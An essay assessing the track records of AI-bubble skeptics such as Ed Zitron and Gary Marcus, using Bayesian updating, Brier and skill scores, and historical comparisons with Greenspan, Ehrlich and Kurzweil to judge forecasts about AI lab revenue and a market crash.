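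Suspicion of the labs had become a much bigger part of Zitron's work, but he was still making his older economic argument in May 2026. In *ai is too expensive*, published in Where's Your Ed At, he assumed for the sake of argument that Anthropic's latest run rate was real, and wrote that he couldn't find "an economic scenario where this pays itself off".

People can reasonably change their reasons and keep their conclusion. Suppose an engineer thinks a bridge is unsafe because it looks rusty. If an inspection finds that the rust is harmless but the foundations are cracked, the engineer should still want to close the bridge, because the cracks would worry somebody who had never heard about the rust. But if the inspection finds nothing and the engineer decides that somebody bribed the inspector, the only evidence for the bribe is that the inspector disagreed.

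Surprisingly good figures are some evidence of fraud. Suppose that 2% of fast-growing startups fake their revenue, that half of the fakers would report a figure as surprising as Anthropic's, and that only 5% of honest startups would. The chance that a startup with such a figure is faking it is then 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.049), or about 17%. That would justify looking closely at the accounts, but anyone who alleged fraud from the figure alone would be wrong about five times out of six.

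The accounts later showed that Anthropic's revenue averaged about $3.9 billion a month in the second quarter of 2026, well above the April figure that Zitron doubted. His own documents confirmed OpenAI's revenue for 2025. A skeptic on Hacker News had handled the same doubts better. In an argument with simianwords, this commenter said that run rates have no official definition, called Anthropic's figures "pretty sketchy", and wanted to see the prospectus before deciding.

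A forecaster who loses one reason for a prediction should become less confident in it, even after finding another. If weak demand was half of the case for a collapse in 2024, strong demand should have made a collapse seem less likely in 2026. Marcus's argument that the labs have no lasting advantage over each other has held up better than the fraud theory, because he was already making it in 2023 and it doesn't depend on anybody's accounts being false.

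### What his defenders value and his critics guess

Some readers ignore Zitron's forecasts and read him for the documents. In October 2025, for instance, he published figures for what Anthropic had paid Amazon for computing. In *How much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services*, isoprophlex wrote that Zitron's style "isn't for everybody" but that the numbers, if correct, pointed to a significant deflation of the bubble "coming soon".

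The numbers do seem to have been correct. Zitron reported, based on a leak, that Anthropic paid Amazon $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The company's filings show $4.38 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for those months, which is consistent with his figure if Anthropic also paid other suppliers. They also show revenue of $2.55 billion, so Anthropic paid Amazon alone more than it earned from all its customers.

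It didn't follow that the bubble would soon deflate. A commenter called swyx, who admitted to having "a dog in this fight", replied that the same test would have ruled out some of the best technology companies of the past 20 years. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its computing costs.

Zitron's critics also make claims that they haven't checked. Luu guesses that most of Zitron's factual statements are wrong, but admits he hasn't taken a random sample. He also suspects that Zitron's anger is an act. Luu quotes the programmer Juho Snellman, who used to think Zitron was incompetent but now sees "intentional deception", because the errors all seem to favor the same side.

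Three of the four errors Lee found in the Anthropic spreadsheet lowered the 2025 total, which helped Zitron's argument, and one raised it. If each error were equally likely to go either way, at least three out of four would lower the total 31% of the time, so the spreadsheet is very weak evidence of dishonesty. One-sided errors can also arise because people check a result more carefully when they dislike it. Zitron thought his $3.6 billion total revealed a scandal, whereas someone who had expected $4.5 billion would have looked for a mistake.

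Zitron also guesses at motives. In a Reddit comment that Luu reproduces, he wrote that his work is thorough, "which is frustrating for people that do not do thorough work". He also suggested that some men dislike him because they find emotional honesty difficult. Neither remark addresses a particular error. In *The Beginning Of History*, he complained that people who promote bubbles never admit their mistakes and promised to point back to that sentence "one way or another", which he could do when correcting the spreadsheet.

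### Right or wrong, for good or bad reasons

Luu points out that someone could have a terrible record despite perfectly reasonable arguments, or be right every time for reasons that make no sense. He thinks readers are spared this difficulty with Zitron, who in his view is wrong about both the outcomes and the reasons. That isn't quite true of the skeptics' whole record, which contains some of each:

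| | Sound reasons | Unsound reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Right outcome** | Zitron and Marcus, 2024: labs with similar models will cut their prices | Marcus, 2024: profits will be elusive because price wars will keep revenue low |
| **Wrong outcome** | Anthropic, 2025: its revenue will roughly triple in 2026, to more than $15 billion | Zitron, March 2026: Anthropic can't have made $4.5 billion in 2025 |

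Anthropic badly underestimated its own growth in the forecast cited in Understanding AI's *It still doesn’t look like there’s an AI bubble*, even though it had all its sales data. The company took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. This is a good reason to be forgiving toward outsiders who also guessed too low.

A correct prediction made for unsound reasons is probably the most misleading of the four combinations. Marcus said profits would be elusive, and they mostly have been, so a reader might trust his explanation too. But anyone who relied on that explanation would have expected low revenue and failed to predict one of the fastest revenue increases in business history.

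A forecaster's reasons matter most when there are only a few results to judge by. Over ten forecasts, luck can easily hide the difference between a good method and a bad one, so you may learn more by checking the method than by counting successes. You can rely mostly on the success rate once there are hundreds of similar forecasts.

Every failed argument looks foolish afterwards, so it helps to ask what a careful reader could have found at the time. Lee found the missing weeks in Zitron's spreadsheet months before Anthropic published its accounts, so the argument based on that spreadsheet was bad whatever the accounts showed. Nobody in 2024 could have looked up how much businesses would pay for AI in 2026, so a wrong forecast of that spending doesn't by itself make an argument bad.

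## Scoring confident forecasts, and the defence of being early

A failed forecast should count more heavily against someone who was more sure of it. Suppose two people predicted that the AI bubble would burst in 2024, one giving it a 55% chance and the other 99%. Both were wrong about the date, but the person who said 99% was far more overconfident.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that people had been arguing about how to check weather forecasts for more than half a century. His answer, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

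Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − x)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

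Exaggerating your confidence worsens your expected score under this rule. Someone who is 70% sure can expect to score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 by saying 70%, and about 0.29 by saying 99%. Newsletter readers, however, reward certainty. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who thinks the surest way to build a following is to take positions that "leave no room for doubt".

### Hiding failures among easy successes

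Five failed forecasts at 99% give an average score of 0.98, which is very bad. Suppose the same forecaster was also 99.99% sure of 1,000 statements that could hardly fail, such as that OpenAI would either raise more money or run out of it. Those statements add almost nothing to the total, so the average falls to 4.9 ÷ 1,005, or about 0.005. That looks nearly perfect, but as Luu points out, it gives no reason to believe the forecasts that people care about.

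Comparing the forecaster with a simple reference forecaster fixes this. Let the reference also say 99.99% for the 1,000 easy statements, but 50% for the five hard ones. Its average is about 0.00124. The skill score is 1 minus the forecaster's score divided by the reference's:

1 − 0.00488 ÷ 0.00124 ≈ −2.9

A score below zero is worse than the reference. Without the 1,000 easy statements, the score would be 1 − 0.98 ÷ 0.25, which is also about −2.9, so adding easy statements no longer improves the score.

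A rule that always predicts more of the same is a tougher benchmark than a coin flip. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from experts, and the average expert did slightly worse than simple rules of this kind, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. In 2024, such a rule would have predicted that AI revenue, spending and funding would all keep growing, and it would have been more accurate than both Zitron and Marcus.

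### Guessing how sure somebody was

Zitron and Marcus rarely state probabilities, so a reviewer has to infer them from the wording. Luu rates the confidence of several of Zitron's claims at "6 9s or above", or at least 99.9999%. Luu attaches a confidence level to his own predictions and says he has never been wrong about one he held anywhere near that firmly.

Taken literally, six nines (99.9999%) means being wrong once in a million forecasts, so a single miss would be strong evidence of overconfidence. But Zitron's line that Google should have fired its chief executive over the Gemini target was partly a joke. He probably wouldn't have risked $1 million to win $1 on Gemini's user count, so six nines seems too high an estimate of his confidence.

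For the Brier score, this matters less than you might expect. Five of Zitron's forecasts with clear outcomes are the three-quarter deadline he gave AI in March 2024, Character.AI, Gemini, Cursor and the pop by mid-2026. Only the one about Character.AI came true. This is how he would score if he had held all five with the same confidence:

| Assumed confidence | Brier score |
|---|---:|
| 50% | 0.25 |
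| 55% | 0.28 |
| 70% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.65 |
| 99% | 0.78 |
| 99.9999% | 0.80 |

Zitron scores worse than a coin flip at any assumed confidence above 50%, and his score is almost the same whether you read him as 99% or 99.9999% sure. The logarithmic score, another common measure, would penalise a failed forecast three times as much at 99.9999% as at 99%, so the result would depend mostly on how literally the reviewer took his wording. Five forecasts are too few to measure Zitron's accuracy well, so the table is more useful as an example of how to score forecasts when the forecaster's confidence is uncertain.

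Marcus's two deadlines from August 2024 raise the same problem. "Likely" by the end of the year might mean 70%, which would give him a penalty of 0.49, while "days or weeks" sounds more like 90%, which would give him 0.81. A reviewer could choose between them based on personal preference.

Bets make it clear what forecasters believe, because no sensible person accepts even odds on something they think unlikely. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled public bets, according to Luu's review of futurists. He mostly waits for other people to make rash claims and then bets against those claims. This is a good way to test whether people mean what they say, but it rarely produces forecasts of big changes.

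### Predicting a crash every quarter

Suppose a crash has a 5% chance of starting in any quarter, and a pundit with no insight predicts one every quarter for two years. The chance of eight quarters without a crash is 0.95⁸, or 66%, so the pundit has a 34% chance of being right by luck. Over five years, the chance of being right by luck rises to 64%.

Scoring every forecast, and not only the successful one, exposes this. Say there is exactly one crash in 20 quarters:

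| What the forecaster says every quarter | Brier score |
|---|---:|
| 90% chance of a crash | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.048 |
| 0% | 0.050 |

The pundit who gave a 90% chance of a crash every time predicted the one that happened, but still has by far the worst score. The table also shows a weakness of the Brier score. Someone who insisted that a crash was impossible did almost as well as someone who had the odds exactly right. That difference would matter a lot to anyone who had borrowed money to buy shares, so a good score doesn't prove that an optimist's advice was safe.

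Correctly predicting a crash can be a sign of an unreliable forecaster. If 3% of 90 careful forecasters predict a real crash, and 10 wild forecasters predict a crash half the time whatever is happening, then about three careful forecasters and five wild ones will have predicted it, so most of those who were right will be wild ones.

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, derived a similar result from a formal model and found data consistent with it in two lab experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s surveys of economic forecasters. One of those forecasters, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. He credited his prediction to a visit to a jeans manufacturer who couldn't keep up with demand. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded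 for beating the odds were just lucky*.

Fang's explanation, in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, is that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions. This doesn't apply to everyone who predicts a crash, since some people predict one, with good reasons, after years of making no such prediction. But Zitron has been predicting a collapse in AI shares since 2024, so if one happens in 2027, it won't be enough on its own to show whether he saw something that others missed.

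### Greenspan and the price of being early

In November 2026, Zitron (2026) complained in *Bursting Bubbles* that anyone who calls a bubble early is told that "being early is the same thing as being wrong". He thought the bubble hadn't burst yet but was clearly about to.

Zitron has reason to be annoyed, because it's hard to see how anyone could reliably time a crash. If everybody knew that shares would crash in June, they would sell in May, and the crash would come then. R Street Institute's *Alan Greenspan's 'irrational exuberance,' then and now* makes this point about the most famous early warning during the dot-com boom.

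On December 5, 1996, Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, asked how anyone could know "when irrational exuberance has unduly escalated asset values". Greenspan (1996), in *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society*, gave no date and didn't actually say that prices were too high. Most listeners took it as a warning anyway. This is what happened to two indexes of US share prices, the broad S&P 500 and the technology-heavy Nasdaq:

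| Index | At the speech, December 1996 | Peak, March 2000 | Low, October 2002 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| S&P 500 | 744 | 1,527 | 777 |
| Nasdaq | about 1,300 | 5,049 | about 1,110 |

The S&P 500 figures come from Calculated Risk's *Party Like It's ... 1996* (2009) and two Los Angeles Times articles, *Investors learn a lesson as stock index hits high* and *Market Highlights (and Lows) in 2002*. The first two Nasdaq figures come from ThinkAdvisor's *The Soaring Nineties* (2009) and the Los Angeles Times' *Bull Market Made Final Charge Three Years Ago*.

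Someone who bet $100 against the S&P 500 on the day of the speech would have been down $105 at the peak. The same bet against the Nasdaq would have been down about $290, and most people would have run out of money or given up long before then. Selling shares and waiting was safer, but it meant missing the whole US market's 114% return, including dividends, between the speech and the peak (Elfenbein, 2014, *Irrational Exuberance Turns 18*).

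The crash vindicated Greenspan less than people tend to remember. At its low in the crash, the S&P 500 was still 4% above its level on the day of the speech. It fell below that level in February 2009, more than 12 years after the speech, during a financial crisis that had little to do with the internet. The Nasdaq supports his warning better. At its 2002 low it was roughly 15% below its level at the speech, so people who had ignored him and held on to technology shares had lost money.

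Robert Shiller, the economist whose work helped persuade Greenspan, predicted in 1996 that investors in the S&P 500 would earn nothing, after inflation, over the ten years to January 2006. The forecast failed even though one of the great crashes of the century happened in the middle of that decade, according to Project Syndicate's *Semi-Rational Exuberance*. A crash in AI shares wouldn't automatically make the skeptics' forecasts correct either, if those forecasts specified a date.

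Marcus's August 2023 essay, like Greenspan's speech, asked a question. By November 2026 the essay was about 39 months old, the same age as Greenspan's speech when the market peaked in March 2000. If AI shares keep falling, the essay could look very good. Further falls can't vindicate Marcus's August 2024 forecast, though, because it predicted a collapse within weeks.

A simple way to test whether being early paid is to compare later prices with the price on the day of the warning. On August 2, 2024, the day Zitron called the AI boom's "Black Friday", the Nasdaq closed near 16,800. In October 2026 it reached a record of about 27,600. It would have to fall 39% from that record before someone who sold on the day of the warning could buy back at the same price. A fall that large is quite possible, since the Nasdaq lost 78% between 2000 and 2002.

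### Paul Ehrlich, who was not early

The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1967 that vast famines would come "Sometime between 1970 and 1985" and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death, according to Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026). His 1968 book, *The Population Bomb*, made him famous. Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) reports that he died on March 13, 2026, aged 93. The *New York Times* wrote that his predictions had "proved premature", a phrase that Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn't* quotes with some disgust.

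Ehrlich's famine prediction was wrong rather than premature, because famine deaths fell instead of rising. Large famines killed 29.7 million people in the 1960s, when the population was about 3 billion, and 1.1 million in the 2010s, when it was more than twice as large. The death rate fell by about 99%, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026). Ehrlich expected famine because he thought food production couldn't keep up with population, but it did.

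He also gave odds, which the AI skeptics usually don't. In 1971 he said he would take "even money" that England wouldn't exist in 2000. At 50%, the penalty for being wrong is only 0.25, though the claim was odd enough to suggest that 50% was the wrong number. In 1980 he made a real bet with the economist Julian Simon about the scarcity of resources. Ten years later he sent Simon a check for $576.07, according to the Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb*.

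According to Population Connection, a group that campaigns on population growth, Ehrlich's defense was that nobody could have foreseen how much the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops and modern farming, would raise harvests. That may be true, but it excuses a forecaster only if he left room for surprises, and Ehrlich had announced that the battle to feed humanity was over. The same goes for AI skeptics who say that nobody could have predicted how much businesses would spend on models, because if the spending was unpredictable, they should not have been certain that it wouldn't happen.

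Overconfidence of this kind can do harm. Ehrlich supported ending food aid to countries he thought hopeless, including India. According to a summary of the journalist Dan Gardner's criticism, quoted by Luu, India and Egypt would almost certainly have suffered famines if donors had followed this advice. Both countries later fed much larger populations.

"Early" is a fair description when the predicted event could still happen for roughly the predicted reasons. The skeptics' forecast of a crash in AI shares passes this test, and so does their claim that some labs will never cover their costs. Their forecast that competition would keep the labs' revenue low looks more like Ehrlich's forecast of famines, since revenue has gone up many times over. The claim that models had stopped improving is even harder to defend as early. A friend of Luu's was amazed that people defended it by saying Zitron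 was "just early", since that implies everyone will eventually realize that the models of 2026 were no better than those of 2024.

Ehrlich never abandoned his prediction of disaster, and in 2015 he said his language "would be even more apocalyptic today". Luu had expected him to argue that his warnings had averted the disaster, or that the world had been lucky. Either would have been a better defence than saying the disaster was still coming.

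### How much should a skeptic's belief fall?

When a predicted date for the collapse passes without one, that should make you less confident that there is a bubble, but it doesn't rule one out. For example, someone in 2024 might have thought there was a 50% chance that AI was in a bubble, and a 60% chance that a bubble, if there was one, would last until mid-2026. For simplicity, this example assumes that there would be no collapse without a bubble.

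Now picture 100 possible worlds. AI is in a bubble in 50 of them, and in 30 of those the bubble is still intact in mid-2026. In the other 50 there is no bubble. That leaves 80 worlds in which nothing has burst, and 30 of the 80 contain a bubble:

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 37.5%

Your belief should therefore fall from 50% to 37.5%. The size of the drop depends on how long you thought a bubble could last:

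| Chance that a bubble lasts to mid-2026 | Belief in a bubble, starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 90% | 47% | 89% |
| 60% | 37.5% | 84% |
| 10% | 9% | 47% |

Someone who says bubbles often last for years belongs in the top row and can stay almost as sure that AI is in a bubble, but had no basis for saying "days or weeks". Someone who was 90% sure that any bubble would pop by mid-2026 belongs in the bottom row. Even if they were also 90% sure that AI was in a bubble, they should now think it slightly more likely than not that it isn't. It's inconsistent for a skeptic to make a confident forecast about timing, miss it, and remain just as sure about the bubble.

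New evidence can raise the estimate again. If you think falls like those in Nvidia's and Oracle's shares are twice as likely in a bubble as outside one, then after November 2026 your estimate should rise from 37.5% to about 55%. Zitron could reasonably have become less confident in July and more confident in November.

### Do the optimists' failures excuse the skeptics?

People often respond to criticism of Zitron by asking about all the people who hyped AI and were wrong. Luu answers that Zitron and Ehrlich would be just as wrong if those people had never existed. That must be right, since a forecaster's Brier score doesn't depend on anyone else's forecasts.

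The optimists' record does matter when you are deciding whom to listen to, and much of it is very poor. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects ever-faster technological progress, claimed to be right 86% of the time. Luu checked the list behind that claim for a 2022 review of futurists and got 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% in the same review. Kurzweil also pushes his dates back. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, so that people's remaining time would never run out. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, 18 years later than he first predicted.

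Luu thinks Zitron reasons more like Kurzweil than like any other futurist he reviewed. Both men use numbers to sound authoritative, and both replace a failed forecast with a similar one for a later date. Kurzweil's failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who draws a steep curve and extends it forever, but they don't make a forecast of collapse any more likely.

*Assessing Kurzweil*, which had volunteers rate his predictions, was less harsh, concluding that he was an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment". It argued that even a 30% success rate would be far better than chance, because the predictions weren't answers to yes-or-no questions. If each of 100 bold predictions had a 5% chance of coming true by luck, 30 successes would be impressive, but 7 would be close to the 5 expected by luck. Whether Kurzweil has shown any skill therefore depends on how strictly his predictions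 are graded.

Lenient grading raises nearly everyone's score, but by different amounts. Luu gave a set of 2004 predictions by the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 as written, and 7 or 8 out of 9 for getting the direction right. Yegge thought people had been too generous to him. Zitron and Marcus would gain less, because several of their forecasts about AI companies got both the direction and the date wrong.

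A fair grader might at least measure lateness against how far ahead the forecaster was looking. If someone in 1960 predicted an event for 2010 and it came in 2011, that is a near miss. If the AI bubble did pop in November 2026, Marcus, who was looking four and a half months ahead in August 2024, missed by about five times that long. Zitron missed by less than the seven or eight months he was looking ahead when he said mid-2026.

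Graders can be biased, and a comment on *Kurzweil's predictions* suggests a way to measure this. Some raters judge the original prediction and others judge its opposite, and neither group is told who made it. For example, one group might judge the statement "AI agents disappointed their users" and the other "AI agents did not disappoint their users". If 70% of the first group and 60% of the second agree, the total is 130%, which means the wording is so loose that many people would agree with either version.
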